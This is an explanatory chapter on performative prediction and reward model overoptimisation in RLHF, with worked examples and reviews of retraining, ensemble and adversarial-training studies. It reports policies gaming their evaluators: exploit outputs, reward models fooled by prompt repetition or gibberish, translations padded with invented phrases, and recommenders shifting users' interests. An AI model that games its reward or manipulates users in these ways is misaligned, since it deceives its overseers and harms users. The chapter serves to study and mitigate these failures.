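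*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls predictions *performative* when they influence the outcomes they predict. The word comes from the philosophy of language, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. A performative utterance, such as "I promise", performs an action instead of describing one. The theory applies to training on feedback in two ways, because the model that learns can be either the policy or the evaluator.

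### The distribution map

Supervised learning usually looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of examples $z$. Perdomo and colleagues replace that distribution with a *distribution map*, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which is the distribution of examples that arises once the model with parameters $\theta$ is in use. A model's average loss on its own data is its *performative risk*:

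$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that its own use produces:

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Retraining a stable model on fresh data gives back the same model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is also easier to check than optimality, because it requires data from only one model. To check optimality, a developer would need to know what data every other model would produce.

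### A coin whose bias depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. A feature $X$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts heads with probability $\frac12 + \theta X$. The true probability of heads is

$$\tfrac12 + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

where $\mu$ is the part of the bias that exists anyway and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of the forecast's effect on the coin. Let both be 0.2.

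A forecaster who ignores the effect would choose $\theta = \mu = 0.2$. Once that model is in use, the coin's bias changes to $0.2 + 0.2\times 0.2 = 0.24$, so retraining gives $\theta = 0.24$. In general, each round of retraining gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \mu + \varepsilon\theta_t$$

The next values are 0.248 and 0.2496. They approach the stable point, $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$.

The stable model is not the optimal one. With squared loss, the performative risk works out as

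$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

which is lowest at $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon) \approx 0.333$.

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast of heads when $X=1$ | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.2 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's forecasts are exactly right. The optimal model exaggerates by almost 7 percentage points, yet its loss is lower because the exaggeration makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. In this case, minimising performative risk favours a model that makes the outcome more predictable over one that forecasts it accurately.

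### When retraining converges

Retraining settles down in the coin example because the coin's bias changes only a little with the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version that depends on three numbers:

- $\varepsilon$ is the *sensitivity* of the distribution map. If two models' parameters differ by a distance $d$, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$. The measure is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other.
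- $\beta$ is the *smoothness* of the loss. The gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or in the example.
- $\gamma$ is the *strong convexity* of the loss. As the parameters move away from their best value, the slope of the loss increases by at least $\gamma$ per unit.

If $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. When two models' parameters differ by $d$, their data distributions differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the average gradients on those distributions differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. The average gradient grows by at least $\gamma$ per unit of change in the parameters, so the two retrained models differ by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. Since $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, every round brings the models closer together. For the coin, $\beta$ and $\gamma$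 are both 2, and each round cuts the distance to the stable point by a factor of five.

In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) give two examples of what $\varepsilon$ depends on. For a traffic app, it grows with the number of users. When people manipulate the features a model uses, $\varepsilon$ is larger the more easily they can do so.

Retraining can fail if any of the theorem's conditions is not met. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 whenever it is lower. This could describe drivers who all avoid a road if an app gives it at least a 50% chance of being blocked, and all take it otherwise. A forecast of 1 produces an outcome of 0, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. That produces an outcome of 1, and the forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 indefinitely.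 Each has the maximum squared loss of 1. Retraining never produces a constant forecast of one half, which would have a loss of only 0.25.

The sensitivity condition fails here because the outcome jumps. Forecasts of 0.499 and 0.5 are almost identical but lead to opposite outcomes, so no finite $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

Even when retraining converges, the result may not be good. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close together if the sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex. But *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) shows that, in a simple regression problem, retraining works well if the model affects only the average of the data. If the model also affects the spread, the stable model has a higher performative risk than the optimal one. The coin is an example of the second case, because a more biased coin also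 has a less variable outcome.

### Applicants who adjust their features

*Strategic classification* is the special case in which people change their features to get a better decision. Suppose a bank predicts default from features such as the number of open credit lines. Applicants learn how the model works, and some close a few accounts before they apply. Their predicted risk falls, but their actual chance of default stays the same.

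Perdomo and colleagues describe the distribution map for this case as a procedure. Draw an applicant with original features $x$ and outcome $y$. Let the applicant choose new features $x'$ that maximise the benefit of a lower risk score minus the cost of the change. Then record $x'$ together with the unchanged outcome $y$. If the risk score is $\theta\cdot x'$ and the cost is $\lVert x'-x\rVert^2/(2\varepsilon)$, the best choice is

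$$x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$$

Suppose each unit of a feature adds 0.5 to the risk score and $\varepsilon$ is 0.4. Every applicant then lowers the feature by 0.2 units, which lowers their score by 0.1. If the bank doubles the weight, applicants lower the feature by 0.4 units and their scores fall by 0.4. The ranking of applicants doesn't change, but a bank with a fixed cut-off would approve too many of them.

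The researchers simulated this with credit records from 18,357 people, letting applicants adjust three of the ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but failed to converge when they were easy to change.

Economists would call this a *Stackelberg game*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The bank's best strategy, given how applicants will respond, is the performatively optimal model. A policy trained against an evaluator resembles the applicants because it adjusts its outputs to raise their scores, which may not change their true quality.

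### The policy as the learner

Perdomo and colleagues note that reinforcement learning is a kind of performative prediction, because the choice of policy affects the data. For a language model, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the distribution of prompts paired with the policy's outputs.

The performative risk depends on $\theta$ in two places, so its gradient has two terms. Write $p_\theta(z)$ for the probability of an example under $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$. Then

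$$\nabla \mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\ell(z;\theta)\big]}_{\text{fixed-data term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(z)\big]}_{\text{data-shift term}}$$

The fixed-data term measures how the loss changes if the model changes and the data stays the same. The data-shift term measures how the loss changes because the new model makes some examples more common and others rarer. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, ordinary retraining follows only the fixed-data term, so it can find a stable point but generally not an optimum. At the coin's stable point, for example, the fixed-data term is zero but the data-shift term is −0.1. A slightly larger $\theta$ would reduce the loss, but retraining leaves $\theta$ unchanged.

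Supervised fine-tuning uses a fixed dataset, so its data-shift term is zero. In reinforcement learning on a fixed score, the loss is $-\hat r(x,y)$, which doesn't contain $\theta$, so the fixed-data term is zero. The remaining data-shift term is the policy gradient with its sign reversed.

| Training | Fixed-data term | Data-shift term |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on a fixed dataset | Drives training | Zero |
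| Reinforcement learning on a fixed score | Zero | Drives training |
| Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own best outputs | Drives training within each round | Not zero, but left out of the update |

Supervised fine-tuning is therefore at one extreme, since it only fits the model to the data it is given. Reinforcement learning is at the other, since it raises the score only by changing the data, which are the model's own outputs. This is still true of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the $\log\pi_\theta$ the penalty adds to the loss has an average gradient of zero over the policy's own outputs.

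In reinforcement learning, every policy counts as stable, because if the outputs are held fixed, changing the policy cannot change their average score. Optimality does distinguish between policies, but it is measured by the proxy reward, so in the three-output example the performatively optimal policy writes only the exploit C.

Repeated fine-tuning on a model's own outputs also shows that data can depend on the model without creating pressure towards exploits. If a developer retrains a policy on its own unfiltered outputs, the supervised loss is lowest when the model matches the data, so every policy is stable and nothing changes apart from sampling noise. If the developer instead keeps only the best of every four outputs, a policy that writes more than one of A, B and C is no longer stable. Policies that write only A, only B or only C are all stable, and all have zero loss because they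 predict their own outputs perfectly. Retraining from the base policy still leads to C, because the filter keeps choosing it.

### Supervised learners that influence their data

A supervised learner can acquire something like the data-shift term if it is part of a larger loop. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own inputs. They tested which training methods lead a learner to cause such changes when doing so improves performance.

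In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so the intended forecast for both is zero. But if the model's forecast for the first number is above 0.5, the second number loses all its randomness at the next step. A forecast just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error on the first number, but reduces the next expected squared error on the second by that number's full variance. The total expected error therefore falls if that variance is more than 0.25.

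Models trained with plain gradient descent almost never learned to make the false forecast, because each update treats the current data as fixed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains several copies of a model in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, the models often learned to make the false forecast. A copy that happened to make it had easier data later, so it scored better and its parameters replaced those of worse-scoring copies.

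The outer loop compared models on data that their own earlier forecasts had influenced, so it selected for useful influence as well as accuracy, even though the loss and the inner training method had not changed.

Krueger and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulated news service. The model's task was to predict which article a user would click, and users became more interested in the topic of the article it ranked first. Users who disliked that article became less likely to return. Population-based training improved accuracy faster, but it also changed users' interests more and narrowed the user base sooner. The simulation included these effects by design, so the results show that an outer loop can strengthen them but not how large they are in real services.

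A developer could create such a loop unintentionally. Suppose a company fine-tunes several assistants on fixed datasets, gives each to a different group of users for a month, and builds the next version from the assistant with the best ratings. If one assistant has made its users easier to please, the company will select it partly for that reason. Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving the models between copies of the environment, so that one model's influence would benefit another. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

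An outer loop isn't always necessary. In another test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting always gave it 0.5 more at the current step, and cooperating gave it 1 more at the next. The agent's objective counted only the current reward, so it should have defected. Yet in three of five runs, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent rarely changed its move, so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated the step before. The reward from that earlier move made cooperating appear to increase the current reward.

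### The evaluator as the learner

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) apply the theory with the roles reversed, so the learner is now a reward model with parameters $\phi$. The distribution $\mathcal{D}(\phi)$ consists of prompts and the outputs of a policy optimised against that reward model. The loss measures how badly the reward model predicts raters' preferences between those outputs. Developers repeatedly collect new comparisons, retrain the reward model and optimise a policy against it.

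A reward model is performatively stable if this cycle leaves it unchanged. Wolf and colleagues write that such a model would not be overoptimised, because it would still perform as well as possible on the outputs it had led the policy to produce. Its best possible performance may still be poor, though, if the network can't represent people's preferences or the raters make consistent mistakes.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why a reward model can need retraining even if it was fitted to unlimited data. If no available reward model matches the true reward everywhere, the one that best fits the original policy's outputs generally isn't the one that best fits the optimised policy's outputs. Statisticians call this change in the reward model's inputs *covariate shift* when people's judgments of any given input stay the same.

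The convergence theorem doesn't establish whether the cycle ends, because its sensitivity condition generally fails. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose two outputs score 2.00 and 1.99. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the first. If retraining raises the second score to 2.01, the best policy switches entirely to the second output. The drivers' forecasts alternate because of the same kind of jump.

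*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that such jumps occur whenever several outputs tie for the highest score. If a policy writes each of ten tied outputs equally often, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them moves the other 90% of the probability to it. The highest achievable score barely changes, so a developer who looked only at the average proxy reward might not notice that the policy now behaves differently.

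Real training is less abrupt, since it takes a limited number of steps and rarely reaches the exact optimum. But the theorem's other conditions are also doubtful. A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex in its parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a version of the theorem that measures changes in a model's outputs instead, which makes the convexity condition easier to satisfy. Even this version doesn't obviously cover reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't change if every score rises by the same amount.

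### How a KL penalty smooths the response

A KL penalty removes the jumps. Let $b$ be its coefficient, since $\beta$ now stands for smoothness. The optimal policy is the tilted policy with $\eta = 1/b$, which gives each output $y$ probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/b}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\hat r(y)/b}$ over all outputs.

Suppose retraining replaces $\hat r$ with $\hat r'$ and changes no score by more than $\delta$. Taking logarithms and subtracting gives

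$$\log\pi'(y) - \log\pi(y) = \frac{\hat r'(y)-\hat r(y)}{b} - \big(\log Z' - \log Z\big)$$

The fraction lies between $-\delta/b$ and $\delta/b$. Every term in the sum $Z$ changes by a factor between $e^{-\delta/b}$ and $e^{\delta/b}$, so $Z$ as a whole does too, and $\log Z$ changes by at most $\delta/b$. Therefore

$$\big|\log\pi'(y) - \log\pi(y)\big| \le \frac{2\delta}{b}$$

Suppose the base policy writes each of the two earlier outputs, which score 2.00 and 1.99, half the time. With $b = 0.1$, adding 0.02 to the lower score raises that output's share from 47.5% to 52.5%, instead of from 0% to 100%. Xu proves a similar guarantee for an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading out its probability.

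The bound is useful only for small corrections. If raters discover that C deserves 0 instead of 3, $\delta$ is 3, and with $b = 0.25$ the bound allows probabilities to change by a factor of up to $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion. For convergence, the response to a change in the reward model must be weak as well as smooth.

A simple example about answer length shows the difference. Suppose the base policy's answers average 400 words, with a standard deviation of 100, and the ideal length is 500. Let $L$ be the length in hundreds of words, and let the true reward be $-\frac12(L-5)^2$. The reward model can only fit a straight line, $\hat r = wL$, to the true rewards of the current policy's answers. In each round, the developer retrains the policy from the base model and discards the old data.

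If the lengths follow a normal distribution with mean $m$, the best-fitting slope is $w = 5 - m$. Tilting the base policy by that slope gives a new average length of $4 + w/b$. Each retrained slope is therefore

$$w_{t+1} = 1 - \frac{w_t}{b}$$

and the process converges only if $b$ is greater than 1. The table shows the average length in words after each round:

| KL coefficient | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Long run |
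|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b=2$ | 450 | 425 | 438 | 431 | Settles at 433 |
| $b=1$ | 500 | 400 | 500 | 400 | Alternates for ever |
| $b=0.8$ | 525 | 369 | 564 | 320 | Swings ever more widely |

With $b=1$, the first reward model rewards longer answers, and the policy moves to exactly the right length, 500 words. At that length, slightly longer answers are no better than slightly shorter ones, so the next reward model is flat. The next policy therefore goes back to the base model's 400 words. The slope alternates between 1 and 0, as the forecasts do in Perdomo and colleagues' example.

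With $b=2$, the cycle reaches a stable point at 433 words, the average that the same KL penalty would produce with the true reward. The reward model is still wrong about very long answers, but the policy hardly ever writes them. This is the benefit of stability that Wolf and colleagues describe. But the penalty also keeps the answers shorter than the ideal length. A reward model that could fit a curve would avoid the problem in this example, because it could learn the ideal length from the first batch of answers.

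### Where the analogy stops

Performative prediction is broader than exploitation because the data can shift in any direction. Krueger and colleagues describe a system that warns drivers about collisions. If it works, drivers brake and its predictions turn out false, as intended. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe schools that predict which students may not graduate in order to help those students. The bank's interest rate and the coin are self-fulfilling cases, where outcomes shift towards the prediction.

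The convergence theorem treats these cases alike, because sensitivity measures the size of a shift but not its direction. If $\varepsilon$ is −0.2 in the coin example, a forecast of heads makes heads less likely. Retraining then goes from 0.2 to 0.16, 0.168 and 0.1664, and settles at about 0.167, converging at the same rate as before.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also count adversarial attacks on classifiers as performative prediction, since the altered images depend on the model under attack. There the shift always works against the model, because the attacker chooses it for that purpose. A policy's outputs instead shift towards high scores, which hurts the evaluator's accuracy only where high scores and large errors go together. This link has to be established separately, as the covariance formula does for the tilted policy, because it doesn't follow from the data's dependence on the model.

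A distribution map also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. This holds for a reward model if the developer restarts the policy from the same base each time, but if each round continues from the previous policy, the outputs also depend on earlier reward models. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe extensions of the theory that allow for this dependence, but those need their own sensitivity conditions.

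The theory's measure of success, accuracy on the data that a model brings about, can also be a poor goal. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how the predictions affect the outcome, but also shows that accurate predictions are often undesirable.

The same can happen to an evaluator. Suppose a reward model correctly scores the mediocre output A at 0.5 but wrongly scores the good output B at 0, and also scores C at 0. A policy that fully optimises this reward writes only A. The reward model then correctly scores everything the policy writes, so retraining on those outputs leaves it unchanged. It is performatively stable, yet the policy's average true reward is 0.5, below the base policy's 0.550. Casper and colleagues warn of this danger when developers train the reward model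 and the policy together, because feedback can hardly correct an error once the policy has stopped producing varied outputs.

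## Whether retraining the evaluator removes the pressure

Developers can respond to an exploit by collecting new judgments of the policy's latest outputs and retraining the evaluator on them. The argument for retraining is that training the policy makes exploits common, so people who can correct them are more likely to see them. In the three-output example, only about two of 1,000 comparisons between outputs of the base policy would compare the exploit C with A or B. After training with $\eta = 2$, about 200 in 1,000 would. If developers wait until $\eta = 4$, the number falls to about 129, because most comparisons are then between C and itself.

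The doubtful argument is that retraining changes the evaluator but not the way the policy learns from it. The next policy therefore moves towards whatever the repaired evaluator still overrates. Suppose there is a second exploit, D, which is also worth 0 and also scores 3, but which the base policy writes only once in a million outputs. If developers correct one exploit at a time and restart the policy from its base with $\eta = 6$, the results are:

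| Evaluator | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Share of D | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03% | 0.06% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.001 |
| C corrected | 14.6% | 32.5% | 0% | 52.9% | 0.398 |
| C and D corrected | 30.9% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.845 |

The first policy writes D so rarely that 1,000 comparisons would contain only about two examples, probably too few to correct D's score. Once C is gone, D becomes common in its place.

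Both arguments hold in this example. The pressure towards overrated outputs is the same in every round, but each repair leaves only exploits that are rarer in the base policy or less overrated, so true reward rises. Whether repeated retraining works in practice depends on how many exploits there are and whether correcting one also corrects others like it.

### What an extra round is worth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates the benefit of retraining from its formula for gold reward under reinforcement learning, $d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and retrains the reward model before each one. Every round then adds $\frac{d}{k}\big(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\big)$, and the total is

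$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k)$$

Compared with a single round, retraining adds $\beta d\log k$ to the gold reward.

Suppose $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $d = 4$. A single round gives a gold reward of 1.23. Four rounds that each cover a distance of 1 gain 1 per round, for a total of 4. The difference is $0.5 \times 4 \times \log 4$, or about 2.77.

The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same, so each new reward model is exactly as easy to exploit as the first. It also assumes that distances, measured as the square root of KL divergence, add up, so four rounds of 1 nat each take the policy 16 nats from its starting point. The researchers based this second assumption on their training runs, in which KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They expect the estimate to fail when $k$ is large, since $\log k$ grows without limit and the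 original formula is unreliable over very short distances.

On these assumptions, retraining delays overoptimisation without making any single reward model more robust. Within a round, gold reward still peaks at a distance of 2.72 and then falls. Retraining also leaves $\alpha$ unchanged, so it doesn't recover the reward that selection loses to ordinary noise in the scores.

### Four rounds of retraining

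Wolf and colleagues tested repeated retraining on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions for chat assistants. In each round, a policy with 410 million parameters generated pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters on these choices and then optimised the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated most versions of the experiment with eight random seeds.

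In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point exceeded about 200 nats. In later rounds, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL divergence, provided the policy restarted each time from the supervised model. Proxy and gold scores also moved closer together with each round, a better result than the constant $\beta$ in the estimate above would suggest. But the gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth in every version.

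Training the reward model on the pooled comparisons from all rounds worked best. Part of the advantage may come from having more data, since the pool held 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. The experiment had no reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons from the initial policy, so the effect of newer data can't be separated from the effect of more data. However, the version that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons had no more data than the first round and still avoided the collapse. This suggests that fresh outputs help even without more data, although this version had only four seeds.

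Old comparisons are useful because each new reward model starts from the same untrained state. Suppose the second policy has stopped producing C. If the third reward model is trained only on that policy's outputs, its training data will include no comparisons with C, and it may overrate C again.

Restarting the policy mattered too. When each round continued from the previous policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. The policy that writes C 99.8% of the time would have the same problem. Even with a perfect evaluator, a batch of 512 outputs would contain on average one that wasn't C, so training would have almost nothing better to reinforce.

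As a compromise, they also tried starting each round from a weighted average of the parameters at the beginning and end of the previous one. The gold score improved steadily but was still lower than with full restarts by the fourth round, and the method couldn't recover the most overoptimised runs. Full restarts, however, discard useful changes along with the exploits.

These models are very small by current standards, and four rounds can't show where the process ends. The convergence theorem from the previous section can't either, because its conditions generally don't hold here.

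### Getting more from existing labels

New human judgments are expensive, so researchers have also tried to improve the evaluator without them. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, using the same importance weights that Nguyen and colleagues applied to offline preference training. With unlimited data, this produces the same reward model as training on fresh comparisons.

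With limited data, a few comparisons can have nearly all the weight. For the policy at $\eta = 4$, a comparison of C with B has a weight of about 290, and one of A with B about 0.013. Only about two in 1,000 comparisons from the base policy compare C with anything else, so with 1,000 comparisons the new reward model would depend almost entirely on those two.

Raising each weight to the power 0.001 reduced this problem in the language-model experiments. That makes the weights nearly equal, since even a weight of a million becomes 1.014. The method still did well at summarising Reddit posts. Averaged over three seeds, the gold model judged the summaries from a 1-billion-parameter model better than the reference summaries 73.6% of the time with two corrections to the reward model, compared with 62.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

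Much of that gain probably comes from another part of the method, which measures the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one each time the reward model changes. In a separate test with one seed, ordinary training had a win rate of 59.6%, and changing only the penalty raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one correction and 71.7% with two. A toy problem with two-dimensional actions gives cleaner evidence for the weights, because the researchers didn't flatten them there. Each corrected reward model was more accurate near the current policy, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while ordinary training stalled.

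Developers can also train several reward models on the same labels and trust only what they agree on. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models with different random seeds and scored each output by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Neither method led to overoptimisation under best-of-n, even with 12,500 samples. Under reinforcement learning, both reduced overoptimisation, but preventing it also required a small KL penalty. Taking the lowest score helps only if at least one model doesn't overrate the output, and models trained on the same data are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

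### Searching for exploits in advance

Retraining on the policy's outputs corrects an exploit only after the policy has found it. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for exploits earlier by training a second policy to fool the reward model. This is adversarial in the ordinary sense of the word, since someone does intend an attack. The method, Adv-RM, gives the attacking policy the reward

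$$\hat r_1(y) - \lambda\,\hat r_2(y)$$

as long as the target reward model, $\hat r_1$, scores the output above the average for ordinary answers. The second reward model, $\hat r_2$, acts as a check, and $\lambda$ is large, so the attacking policy gains most from outputs that the second model scores very low.

The researchers keep the outputs on which the two models disagree unusually strongly. They pair each one with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and label the ordinary answer as better, without asking a person to judge. They then add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, retrain the reward model from scratch and attack it again.

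They first tried the attack on three leading reward models with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Human judges found that it succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

The researchers then used the method to train smaller reward models. After two rounds the attack stopped working, and policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. In a test with a gold model, the best quality that a policy reached rose only a little, so the main benefit was that quality declined later. The process took three times as much computing time as ordinary RLHF. Bukharin and colleagues also acknowledge that the attacking policy may miss an output that both reward models overrate.

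In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) take the hard examples from the policy itself. They first trained a reward model to prefer GPT-4o's English translations of colloquial Chinese subtitles to those of a 7-billion-parameter model, and it picked GPT-4o's 99.5% of the time. But the smaller model, when trained against this reward model, learned to earn high scores by adding phrases that weren't in the subtitles, such as "It's great!"

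RIVAL trains the reward model and the policy in turn. The reward model learns to score GPT-4o's translations above the policy's latest ones, and the policy then learns to reduce the difference in scores. GPT-4o's average rating of the policy's translations rose from 3.13 before training to 3.68 after the second round, but fell to 3.53 after the third. Supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4o's translations reached 3.46.

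On a standard translation benchmark, the researchers also trained the reward model to predict BLEU, a measure of how many words and phrases a translation shares with a reference. Translation quality between Chinese and English then rose in all three rounds. The dataset also changed, so this doesn't establish that training on BLEU prevented the late decline.

The labels in this method become less reliable as the policy improves. They always rank GPT-4o's translation above the policy's, which is a reasonable guess at the start. If the policy became as good as GPT-4o, about half of the labels would be wrong.

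### Fresh judgments and frozen scores

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) gives conditions under which repeated retraining provably ends well. In each round, the current policy writes several answers to a prompt and a person picks the best. The learner refits the reward model to all the choices so far, then tilts the original policy towards the new scores with a fixed $\eta$. The method is "greedy" because the learner uses its current reward estimate without a bonus or penalty for uncertainty.

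Kang measures how much true reward a developer would lose by using the reward model's top-ranked answer instead of the truly best one. The expected total loss stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are.

The proof starts from the fact that the policy never stops exploring. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, tilting changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most $e^{2\eta B}$, so every answer that the original policy can write keeps appearing at some minimum rate. A reward model that ranks the wrong answer first also predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by some minimum amount. Each round brings new evidence against every such reward model. The probability that one of them still fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the losses also shrink exponentially and their sum is finite.

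Reinforcement learning against a frozen reward model also samples outputs from the current policy, but it collects no new judgments of them. Each time the policy writes C, the reward model returns the same score of 3, and nothing in training can correct it. In Kang's procedure, someone eventually compares C with B and picks B, which provides new information about the evaluator's errors.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. People's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward, and the reward model must be able to represent that reward exactly. The answer-length example in the previous section, where retraining could swing back and forth for ever, violates the second assumption. Kang also assumes that the best answer to every prompt leads the others by a minimum margin.

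Even when the assumptions hold, the fixed limit may be very large. The proven limit grows with the factor $e^{2\eta B}$, which is about 26 billion when $\eta = 4$ and scores are between −3 and 3.

Under the same assumptions, Kang proves that the expected loss also falls exponentially with the number of comparisons in a fixed dataset from the original policy. The theorem about repeated retraining therefore doesn't show that the comparisons have to come from the latest policy. It does show that a feedback loop between policy and reward model needn't do lasting harm if the labels are true.

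### Closing loopholes one at a time

Instead of retraining an evaluator, developers can add a rule against each exploit they find. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, studied the effect of further training after each patch. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of which recreate real regulations without the amendments that later closed their loopholes. A 30-billion-parameter model wrote plans for getting a high score under the rules, for example by cutting the cost of a flight. A second model translated each plan into actions and calculated the outcome.

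After every round of reinforcement learning, the researchers turned each successful exploit into a new rule and added it to the prompt. Plans that broke a rule received no reward. Across the 32 historical settings, the trained model rediscovered an average of 61.3% of the loopholes that real amendments had closed. Without training, the same model found 42.8% when given its own growing list of rules. Updating the model's parameters therefore made the search more effective than adding rules alone.

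In a simulation of US drug-patent law, the first patch closed a loophole that let drug companies repeatedly delay cheaper generic versions. Congress had closed the same loophole in 2003. Later patches resembled reforms that politicians have proposed but not passed.

Liu and colleagues then extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five settings. Scores mostly peaked early, so later exploits generally scored no higher than the first ones. But the model kept finding loopholes until the end. Many later plans scored lower and used the same underlying trick, reworded to comply with the new rules. The researchers explain that many patches banned the visible form of an exploit without blocking its mechanism.

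This is good evidence against relying on narrow patches, but weaker evidence about retraining. The simulator and its scoring method stayed fixed, so nobody corrected the evaluator itself. Unlike a rule, which covers only the cases its wording describes, a retrained reward model may generalise from one corrected example to similar ones. The training reward also gave an extra half point to plans that beat the best score so far, which encouraged the search for new exploits.

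### Errors that the labellers share

Retraining fits an evaluator to its labels, so it can only be as good as they are. Random mistakes in the labels do limited damage because they largely average out. If each rater picks the worse of two outputs 25% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of nine raters is wrong in only about 5% of comparisons. But if all the raters misjudge the same quarter of the comparisons, the majority is still wrong in 25% of them, and hiring more raters or running more rounds doesn't help.

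Most of the experiments above can't detect shared errors. In some tests, Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of their comparisons to imitate disagreement among raters, but they did so at random. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the true reward, so the labels were correct by definition. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists the mismatch between labels and what people really want as a separate source of overoptimisation, which its experiments don't capture. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o both as the model translator and as a judge, so any flaw in its own style that GPT-4o doesn't detect could pass into the policy and still earn a good rating.

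If raters preferred C to B, retraining would confirm C's high score. The policy would write more C, the raters would approve of it again, and each new batch of comparisons would make the reward model more confident. The simulated robot that only appeared to grasp an object exploited this kind of error. More comparisons from the same camera angle would have reinforced the reward model's mistake, so the researchers had to change what the raters could see.
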